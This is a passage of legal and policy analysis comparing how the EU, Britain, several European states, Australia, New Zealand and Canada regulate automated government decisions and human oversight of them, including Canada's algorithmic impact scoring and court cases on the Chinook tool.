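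But a sentence about Karim's flatmate would not reveal whether the model also raised his score because of his nationality. To detect such a rule, someone with access to the whole model would have to compare results across many claimants. Mike (2026) similarly concludes that people need explanations to contest decisions, but that explanations are insufficient without genuine human oversight and other institutional safeguards.

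The Court also held that a firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. Austria could not exclude access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Public agencies more often fear that fraudsters will learn how to avoid detection, and the GDPR lets legislatures restrict people's rights in order to protect tax and social security systems. Such restrictions must still be necessary and proportionate, so an agency that refused to explain anything would probably struggle to justify its refusal.

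The ruling was about solely automated decisions, which gives an agency another reason to insist that a human makes its decisions. The Dutch authority has since drafted guidance on these explanations. The public could comment on the draft until 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*.

### Britain's replacement rules

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with four new articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. British courts may take that ruling into account but are not bound by it, because it came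 after Brexit.

More significantly, organisations no longer need a contract, explicit consent or an authorising law for most solely automated decisions. Article 22B still restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British agency could therefore automate an income test without finding a specific exception in data protection law, but it would still need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis to let software decide a disability claim from medical evidence. It also needs the power to automate under the statutes that govern its work.

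Article 22C requires an organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the equivalent sections are in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act. They allow the police to withhold these safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

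Ministers can also make regulations declaring whether a particular kind of process involves a human meaningfully. This could give agencies certainty. It could also let a minister declare a cursory check sufficient, although Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. On 31 March the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance. The regulator described the change as a move from banning solely automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them with safeguards.

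*Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London councils from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and a law firm, advises that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. It adds that many decisions not covered by the rules on sole automation still require human review and transparency under other laws.

### The dispute over the British change

The British government thought the old rules were too complex. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, it wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles and encourage innovation while keeping strong protection against unfairness and discrimination. Automated decisions can also be quicker and more consistent.

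A better argument for the change, at least for routine public decisions, is that it gives agencies less reason to stage human review. Under the old prohibition, an agency had a reason to add a clerk who approved everything, because even a weak claim of human involvement might keep it outside the rule. An agency that can openly automate an income test has less need to pretend that a person decides. Its staff can spend their time on the people who object, and those people know that software decided their case.

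Sceptics doubt that the old law was much of an obstacle to automation. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* observes that businesses lobbying for the change often didn't realise that automated decisions were already legal and only sometimes needed human oversight. Government agencies could also automate decisions if Parliament authorised it. Under the new rules, data protection law no longer requires that authorisation for most decisions, which removes one occasion for public debate about whether software should decide at all.

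The safeguards are also weakest for people who do not respond. A right to human intervention would not have helped the many people who never contacted the department under Robodebt. The British safeguards do not require an agency to hear someone before a decision takes effect, so in a case like HMRC's child benefit suspensions, parents could demand human intervention only after the payments had stopped. General administrative law may require an earlier hearing, but a family that needs next week's payment cannot realistically go to court to get one.

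The British change is defensible for decisions that follow fixed rules and use reliable data, where a good review process can correct the occasional mistake, but it is much harder to defend for accusations of fraud or for suspensions that leave people without money. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, considers the new rules and a related change on reusing data to train AI to be Britain's most significant departure from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

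### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates certain AI systems as "high-risk" even when a human makes the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. They also include systems that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and some that police use, for example to assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will commit an offence.

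The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside it. The Act is less clear about tools that only select benefit claims for checking, because their makers can argue that the tools do not assess eligibility. But the Act's general exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply to a listed system that profiles individuals, so an agency could not rely on the exemption just because a caseworker looks at the file later.

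Article 14 requires the company or agency that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
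- stop the system safely.

When an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

The agency that uses the system has duties of its own under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. Where the agency controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It generally has to tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first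 using it.

The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This is a short period for public benefits, because a parent who receives a repayment demand two years after the agency scored her claim may find that the record she needs no longer exists.

These duties would have prevented some of the failures described in earlier chapters, since a tool with no working override would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But the person who oversees the system need not be the official with the legal power to decide. An agency could appoint a well-trained engineer who monitors error rates and can switch the system off, while nobody with delegated authority considers individual claims. National administrative law still has to determine who may make the decision.

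Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further than the GDPR on explanations. It covers decisions that an agency bases on the output of most high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A caseworker who refuses a benefit claim after reading a risk score could not avoid this duty by saying that she made the decision herself. But EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

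None of this helps claimants yet. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The EU institutions agreed in May to delay them, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July. The duties for benefits, migration and law enforcement systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so in practice it probably won't apply until then either. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

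### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the same package of reforms. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement of when organisations may make one. It would also clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

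AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The campaign network EDRi (2026) raised a similar objection. The change would probably have little practical effect on public agencies, because they would still need an authorising law with safeguards. It would mainly benefit businesses such as lenders and insurers.

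The change may not happen. Member states' governments negotiate through the Council of the EU, and a draft compromise from its presidency in February 2026 appears to have dropped the new version of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act half of the package but not on the GDPR half, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The original Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment therefore still applied that month.

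## Laws that say when a machine may decide and who answers for it

Article 22 of the GDPR lets EU countries authorise software to decide alone if the authorising law contains suitable safeguards. Each country chooses which decisions to automate. Germany and Finland try to confine software to decisions that follow fixed rules. Italy wants an official to remain the author of each decision, and France wants people to stay in control of the algorithm's rules. In Britain and Australia, statutes let a computer decide and hold an official responsible for the result.

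### Germany and Finland: software for the clear cases

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning an area of judgement that the courts will not redo. In Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), lawyers from several countries analyse Conticelli's restaurant case. The German contributors write that legislators did not trust software to weigh competing considerations or interpret uncertain legal terms, so they meant to allow full automation only where the facts lead to a single lawful outcome. The contributors doubt that machine learning would be worth the trouble under this rule, since an ordinary if-then program can already do everything the rule permits.

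The limit can be hard to apply. Suppose a city must pay the "reasonable cost" of flood repairs to any homeowner below an income limit. The word "must" suggests that the city has no discretion. Its software compares each bill with past repairs and rejects any above €5,000. Jonas claims €7,000 because he lives on an island and every builder charges for the ferry. His bill may well be reasonable, but the software cannot take the ferry charge into account.

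Read literally, section 35a might allow this refusal. German courts usually hold that a word like "reasonable" has one correct application in each case, which judges can determine themselves, so the word gives the city no margin of appreciation. But the legislators distrusted software that interprets uncertain terms, so the more convincing reading is that section 35a does not allow the refusal. The €5,000 ceiling is not in the statute. Somebody at the city made it up, and the city uses it to decide Jonas's claim before anyone has looked at his house.

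Section 24 of the same German act offers Jonas some protection. It requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the system would not otherwise pick up. If Jonas mentions the ferry, the city must consider it, which it cannot do if its software ignores comments, as the housing department's did in Ana's case.

Section 35a is well known but has a narrow reach, because Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits. The social code lets software decide alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not mention discretion. Section 35a's strict limit therefore does not cover most of the benefit decisions for which claimants might want it.

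Under Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, whether an authority may automate a decision depends more on the individual case than on the wording of the statute. The authority may automate the decision if nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must apply rules that people have written in advance, which excludes models that derive their own rules from data. A person whose claim fails must generally be able to have a human reconsider it free of charge.

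This works better for Jonas. The city could let software pay ordinary bills and send his to an official. Once she had decided that €7,000 was reasonable, the software could check his income and make the payment. The weakness is that the authority itself decides beforehand which circumstances need a human. Australia's welfare department, for example, would presumably have said that averaging someone's income needed no individual consideration.

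Conticelli reports a similar rule in Catalonia and Andalusia, which allow full automation only for decisions without discretion. In Estonia, opponents of tree felling argued in a series of cases that AI had decided on felling permits, which would have been unlawful because the decisions involved discretion. According to the Estonian contributor to Zußner and Wang, the forestry authority had used other electronic tools, which left its staff free to exercise discretion. A Tallinn court added in 2022 that the authority would have been responsible for the decisions whatever tool it had used.

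Limiting software to rule-bound decisions does not guarantee anyone a hearing. German courts generally do not require an authority to hear an applicant before refusing a benefit she does not yet receive. The authority must give reasons, but it can add missing ones later, even during the court case. If the applicant was eligible, the court would award her the benefit directly. If the authority still had a choice to make, the court would order it to decide again without the software.

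### Italy and France: people behind the algorithm

Italy's case law grew out of a dispute over the education ministry's use of an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers because nobody could establish how the algorithm had produced these results.

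The judges thought agencies should be encouraged to use automation to sort large numbers of applications by predetermined rules. But they treated the algorithm's formula as a legal rule, which must be public, reasonable and proportionate like any other. A court must be able to examine everything from the design of the program to the entry of the data. In another ruling that year, the Council required agencies to accompany the formula with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule it applies.

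That translation lets a lawyer check the program against the statute. In August 2024 a regional court in Rome found that a formula for calculating tariffs included only part of the regulations. A similar comparison in Australia could have revealed that software was still cancelling jobseekers' payments after the wording of the law changed from "must" to "may".

The 2019 rulings also established a principle of non-exclusivity, under which a person can insist that an official take part in the decision and be able to confirm or reject the algorithm's result. The exceptions in Article 22 apply, including the one for laws that allow fully automated decisions. The Italian parliament can therefore set the principle aside for a particular benefit by passing a law.

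Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for them. Agencies must also respect that person's autonomy and power to decide, so a signature alone is not enough. This requirement will be hard to enforce where an official has four minutes for each file and cannot see why the system recommended a refusal. Sole responsibility could also be unfair to the official, because the managers who bought the system and set the workload may have had more influence on the result.

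France allows government agencies to make decisions based solely on an algorithm. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld the law permitting this, partly because the law contained several safeguards. The agency must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. If she asks the agency to reconsider, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council also ruled that an agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the agency controls and validates the changes.

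The limit on self-revising algorithms may cover fewer systems than it appears to, because many machine learning models learn once from past data and then stay fixed until somebody retrains them. The duty to explain is the more important restriction. The French contributor to Zußner and Wang concludes from this duty that agencies can use unexplainable models only to support a human decision.

France also has an unusually strong penalty for concealment. Since July 2020, a decision based on an algorithm has been void if it does not disclose the algorithm to the person affected, even if the result was correct.

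### Britain and Australia: the computer decides and an official answers

Under section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, an officer acting for the Secretary of State may make benefit decisions, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section does not distinguish between decisions that apply fixed rules and decisions that require discretion. Responsibility for a computer's operation also does not require anyone to know about a particular claim. An officer who keeps the payment system running might satisfy the section without having read the rules the system applies.

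Australian statutes usually add a deeming provision, which treats the computer's output as the decision of a stated official. Section 6A, which applied to the jobseeker cancellations, is typical and only two sentences long. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 federal laws that let computers decide. Most of the provisions in these laws were equally short and covered discretionary as well as routine decisions, although a government advisory council had recommended in 2004 that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved.

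Parliament paid little attention to most of these powers. Jobberns and Guihot read the speeches and explanatory papers for the laws they studied and found that most amendments had passed with little or no debate. Section 6A was part of a 2001 bill that amended several laws at once, and the government described it as a cheap way to deduct debts from people's benefits. Under the child support laws, the Secretary of the department may arrange for the use of a program, but its decisions count as the Registrar's, and the Registrar is meant to control its use.

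### A tax letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why a legislature might want a deeming provision. In December 2014 an Australian tax officer entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter to Mr Pintarich about his tax debt. The letter stated that he could settle the debt for about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him the letter had been a mistake and he still owed a large sum in interest.

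The Full Federal Court ruled against Pintarich, two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it. The letter was the outward sign, but the officer had never decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law could not keep assuming that a human mind is behind every official decision when machines were making more and more of them.

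A Dutch court approached a similar problem differently. A man applying for Covid support in 2020 was told on screen that his housing costs were too low, and he could not complete the form. The authority argued that a screenshot was not a decision. According to the Dutch contributors to Zußner and Wang, the Amsterdam District Court disagreed in 2022 because the message was intended to have a legal effect and gave the reason for the refusal. The German contributors would treat the restaurant owner's web page as a decision for much the same reason.

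The Dutch approach is better for the public, because a claimant can read a letter but cannot know what an officer was thinking. Its drawback is that an agency might have to honour its clerical errors, and a misplaced decimal point in a tax letter could be very expensive. A statute could address this by letting the agency correct an obvious mistake quickly, before anyone has acted on it.

A deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich, because it covers decisions that a program makes under an official arrangement, and the tax office had arranged for this program only to write letters. But where software does grant or refuse a claim, such a provision prevents the agency from arguing that nobody made a decision.

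### What a deeming provision adds

Deeming therefore gives people a decision to appeal against and an office that must defend it. Australian law also uses deeming when an agency makes no decision. Under amendments made in August 2026, the law treats a request to reassess a support plan as refused if the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) does not decide on it within 90 days. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the person can then seek a review instead of applying repeatedly.

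But deeming a program's decision to be the Secretary's does not make anyone think about the case. In the Ombudsman's view, section 6A did not make the jobseeker cancellations valid. The Secretary of a large department cannot know about individual decisions that software makes in their name, but can have lawyers check the program against the statute, have staff test it, and stop it when it goes wrong. The newer drafting described by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel imposes such a duty by requiring reasonable steps to keep the program's decisions valid.

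People also have to know that a machine decided. The information regulator's review of 23 Australian agencies with permission to automate found that only four disclosed doing so and another ten did not mention the subject, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One regulator told the public that it did not use AI without human oversight, while other evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically. Both may be true, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but the statement would still mislead readers.

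A deeming provision names an official as responsible for a program's decision and gives people a right to challenge it. That falls well short of accountability unless the official must also check the program and tell people about it, and has the power to correct its results.

### Australia authorises automated judgement

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and costs more than A$50 billion a year. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in the scheme's costs and combat fraud. The bill also allowed the scheme's chief executive to arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a state of mind that the law requires.

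In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly let a program make discretionary decisions. Older deeming provisions cover such decisions only by not excluding them. The difference could matter in court, because if section 6A had expressly allowed a program to decide whether cancellation was appropriate, the department could have argued that its software had exercised the discretion. Even then, a program that cancelled in every case would hardly have been weighing the circumstances.

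The bill as introduced listed some provisions for automation and let the minister add any others. To add one that involved judgement, the minister needed only to be satisfied that doing so was "appropriate". The government said it left this open because a computer system's role might be uncertain while the system was still being designed. Brennan and colleagues replied that Parliament should not approve automation until the government could show that the system works. Their objection is persuasive, because Parliament could otherwise authorise a system that nobody has yet been able to test.

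On paper, automation was significantly limited. The chief executive had to issue a standard operating procedure for these decisions, which could automate only their objective elements. But the scheme funds supports that are "reasonable and necessary", which raises the same difficulty as Jonas's claim. Software can count the hours of care in a child's plan, but someone still has to judge how much of that care any parent of a child that age would provide, and how much more the disability requires. Brennan and colleagues also pointed out that Parliament could not veto the procedure.

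Oddly, the bill let only the chief executive correct a program's mistakes by replacing its result with a better one, and did not let the chief executive delegate that power to staff. In a scheme of this size, that could easily create a long queue of corrections. It might also have restricted internal review, because the chief executive may not review decisions they made personally. Officials could still make the final decision after a computer recommendation, which the government's explanatory memorandum called an appropriate check, but the bill did not require them to. Every example of automation in the memorandum involved rejecting a claim.

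Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and it became law the next day, according to NDIS (2026). The department's summary of the final Senate amendments lists no change to the automation provisions. Those provisions took effect seven days after the bill became law, according to Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). An independent review of the new law, due to begin in October 2027, must examine people's rights of review and appeal, but its listed topics do not include automation.

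The Senate added a safeguard for debts. The agency must now tell a participant that it believes she owes money and why, give her 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the debt. This would not have made Robodebt's averaging lawful, and people who never saw the letter would still have been at risk. But the agency would have had to explain its decision even to people who did not respond.

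### Rules for every Australian agency

Parliament was extending automation in one scheme before there was a general framework of the kind the Robodebt inquiry had recommended. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 but had published no conclusions by May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government then asked the Attorney-General to lead work on one, as one of five priorities for AI safety. The government has committed to developing rules, but agencies can already use powers like those in the disability law.

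Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own version on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for federal agencies, which would have to disclose where they automate decisions, let a human override the result in high-risk cases and give people a quick and genuine review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that she accepts automation for routine decisions because it can free officials for cases that need judgement.

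Her bill combines parts of the European designs. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, and require agencies to keep humans accountable. It would not give any agency permission to automate. Parliament has just expressly authorised automated judgement in the disability scheme, so how far the bill would restrain that scheme would depend on the exceptions.

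Brennan and colleagues favour an exception for discretion that unambiguously benefits the person. Software could then waive a late fee but could not refuse to waive one. The exception would be easy to apply to a one-off concession, but harder to apply where a generous decision today might leave the person with a debt next year.

The bill looks unlikely to pass. Bills from independent members seldom pass the House of Representatives without the government's support, and the government has its own framework to write.

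### New Zealand's straightforward decisions

New Zealand's parliament passed a law in late May 2026 that lets the Ministry of Social Development automate more benefit decisions. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (New Zealand Government, 2026), the minister, Louise Upston, says the ministry will automate straightforward decisions that require no discretion. She expects this to give case managers more time with clients. The government also says the law strengthens requirements to manage bias, ensure transparency and maintain appropriate human oversight.

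In principle this is closer to Germany's section 35a than to Australia's disability law. The ministry also has its own standard for automated decisions, but requirements in a statute are the stronger protection because a ministry can usually rewrite an internal standard without asking parliament.

Much will depend on which decisions the ministry considers straightforward. Checking someone's age against the birth register is plainly straightforward. Deciding whether the cost of a heater is "reasonable" takes judgement, but it may look just as simple to the software team, particularly if most claims are for similar amounts. If the ministry published each automated decision alongside the statutory words it applies, outsiders could spot the ones that still need a person.

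## Canada's directive on automated decisions

Like New Zealand's welfare ministry, Canada relies on an internal standard, but Canada's covers most of the federal government. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees how departments are managed, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact and sets safeguards for each level, whereas the US federal memorandum has a single category of "high-impact" AI. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that new systems have had to comply with the directive since April 2020. Amendments on 24 June 2025 aimed to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

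### Software that only assists

Canada's directive covers systems that help an officer decide as well as those that decide alone. This largely avoids the question of whether software alone made a decision, which is often central to European disputes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists fraud estimates, summaries of a client's file and recommendations to approve or refuse as within scope, even if an officer makes the final decision. It also counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. A Canadian department would therefore struggle to argue, as British and Dutch agencies have, that software used to select people for investigation only prepares for a decision.

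The directive does not cover software that only does calculations or applies clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. This is sensible, but a change in the law can take a system out of this category, as it did with Australia's jobseeker cancellations. The Canadian guide tells departments to reassess a system when they modify it significantly, but in Australia only the statute had changed.

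### How the score works

Before using a system on real clients, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth a maximum of 169 points. Up to 55 come from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, and up to 52 from questions about impact, such as whether the decision is reversible and how it affects people's health or income. The rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

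The mitigation questions carry up to 75 points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. A department that scores at least 80 per cent of those points can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

Suppose a department scores 99 risk points for a model that recommends whether to refuse a benefit. That is 59 per cent of the maximum, which puts the model in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also earns 60 mitigation points, its score falls to about 84, just under 50 per cent, and the model drops to Level II, where it may refuse claims on its own. Good records and wide consultation reduce some risks, but they would not make a wrongful refusal less harmful to the claimant.

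The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one. A department that hasn't found out how long a refusal affects people could therefore get a lower score than one that has. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, which should reduce the number of unknown answers but doesn't remove the incentive to leave some unknown.

### What each level requires

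The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these main requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
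| Peer review | None | One expert, or a journal article | One expert, or a journal article | Two experts, or a journal article |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

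At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a human intervenes before the final decision.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, kept the rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It proposed that humans be able to override the system at every level, and that departments record overrides and use them to find faults. Australia's aged care tool would not have met these requirements. The draft also extended the plain-language notice to Level I.

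The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, a civil servant just below the head of the department, answers for the system unless the head names someone else. This official is responsible for the assessment, testing, notices and staff training. Under the draft, the same official would also approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Treasury Board's staff before launch. This is a much fuller duty than the British rule that an officer be responsible for a computer's "operation". But the official does not become the legal decision-maker in each case. An immigration officer who refuses a permit, for example, still has to justify the refusal.

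### A work permit assessment

The immigration department, IRCC, uses two tools to sort applications from people already in Canada who want to extend a work permit or get one after graduating. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes them as sets of rules written by staff, with no machine learning. If an application looks routine, the tool records that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, including any criminal or security concerns, and makes the final decision. An officer assesses all other applications in full. The tools cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

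The assessment, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire, gave the tools 52 risk points and put them in Level II. The mitigation score of 35 was too low for the deduction. IRCC answered that the stakes of these decisions were very high and that the tools' assessments required judgement or discretion, which added four points each. But it rated the effects on applicants' rights, dignity, health and finances, and on the environment, as "little to no impact", which added one point each, because it said the tools could only help applicants. Questions about data contributed 22 of the 52 points, so the score reflects how the tools handle information much more than how a refusal affects an applicant.

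At Level II, the directive allows software to make decisions alone. An officer makes the final decision on these permits because IRCC designed the process that way.

A newer tool for study permit extensions is also in Level II. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a risk score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. On the current scale, the mitigation score would qualify the tool for the deduction and lower its risk score to about 49, but it would be in Level II with or without the deduction.

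### Software approves and officers refuse

IRCC uses this division of labour widely, but according to its *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives the final approval for some electronic travel authorisations and did so for some applicants under a temporary measure for Ukrainians.

There is a good case for automating only approvals. Study permit extensions were taking 162 days on average, and a student who plainly qualifies gains nothing from waiting for an officer to confirm it. If a student is at risk of refusal, an officer reviews the application and can consider an unusual explanation. A mistaken approval is also less likely to ruin someone than one in a benefits programme, where the agency may later demand the money back.

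A mistake by the tool can lead to an unjust refusal, although Immigration News Canada suggests it would probably only cause a delay. Suppose Mei and Farid both qualify for an extension. The tool approves Mei's eligibility, but Farid has changed colleges, so his file goes to an officer for a full assessment. The officer misunderstands why he changed and refuses him. Had the tool approved his eligibility too, the officer would probably never have examined his reasons for changing. If the rules send more applicants from one country to full assessment, more of them may be refused, even though the software has refused nobody.

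An officer may also take the missing approval as a bad sign. For the work permit tools, IRCC gave officers a spreadsheet showing how the tools had sorted each application, and trained them not to be influenced by it. With the study permit tool, officers don't see the rules or the tool's analysis. This should reduce the tool's influence, but an officer who is asked to assess eligibility can presumably work out that the tool has not approved it.

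IRCC checks whether officers would have approved the work permit applicants that the tools approved. This can reveal wrongful approvals, but not whether officers have become harsher on everyone else. For the study permit tool, the department also plans to compare error rates between demographic groups. To find out whether the tool disadvantages people like Farid, it would need to compare refusal rates for similar applicants before and after the tool was introduced. Applicants cannot investigate this, because IRCC says it may keep the work permit rules secret to protect the immigration system.

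### Chinook in the Federal Court

Most of the court challenges concern Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays applicants' information to officers in a more convenient form. IRCC says it contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. But Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a judge's finding that one Chinook module supplies "pre-generated reasons for refusal", which officers can adapt to the applicant.

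In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer in Ankara refused a man a work permit because she or he doubted that the applicant would leave Canada when it expired. The applicant argued that the decision was based on AI in Chinook. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. According to the immigration lawyers' association CILA, he held that the use of AI was "irrelevant" because an officer had decided and the court's task was to review whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

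This inquiry is much less demanding than the American judge's inquiry into the humanities grants, where emails showed that the agency head had been overruled. It also differs from the EU court's approach in SCHUFA, which depends on how strongly a person relies on a score. Brown, however, seems to have had no comparable evidence that Chinook had determined the result.

Later applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons instead of the software. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main cases. In *Raja* (2023), the court rejected a complaint that Chinook had made the process unfair, because the applicant had no evidence that it had caused the officer to overlook anything. But in *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a study permit refusal because the reasons were mostly stock phrases, apparently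 from Chinook, and did not make sense. In *Khosravi* (2023), the court found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan, and warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

*Mehrara* (2024) shows the strength and the limits of this approach. The officer could not see why a self-employed 38-year-old would want to study, although the applicants had explained this in detail. Justice Battista set aside the refusal because the officer's reasons did not address this evidence. He dismissed as speculative the argument that Chinook had restricted the officer's discretion, and held that the department did not have to produce the officer's working notes or the spreadsheet. However, he warned that systematically deleting material from Chinook was not best practice.

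When a court compares the reasons with the evidence, an applicant can win without proving what the software did, but only if the reasons are visibly poor. If an officer barely reads a file and the software supplies a plausible paragraph that fits it, the court may uphold the refusal. To show what happened, the applicant would need records that the department may not have kept. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* notes that the court had already left open in *Ocran* (2022) whether the record was deficient without the Chinook spreadsheets. Administrative Law Matters concludes that people who want to learn how the government uses such tools should rely on access-to-information requests and press for new legislation.

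### Exemptions and compliance

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. This is a serious gap, given that tax authorities were responsible for the Dutch childcare scandal and Britain's child benefit suspensions. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt. Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt too, unless they have been significantly modified since. IRCC's electronic travel authorisation has no impact assessment for this reason, although it is among the few immigration systems that approve people without an officer.

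In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of parliament, IRCC said it had published seven assessments, all at Level II. It said this was more than any other department had and that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It has since published others, including the one for study permit extensions.

The quality of the assessments is harder to judge, because departments score themselves. For the visitor visa system, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) came with a 2018 peer review that predated the directive and did not cover everything it requires. IRCC also lists several sorting tools as needing no assessment because they only assign files to officers. This may conflict with the government's guide, which exempts sorting by rules in legislation but generally covers rules that rest on officials' own judgement. The same list, which seems to predate the study permit tool, gives Chinook's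 assessment as "in progress", although Chinook had appeared in court cases since 2022.

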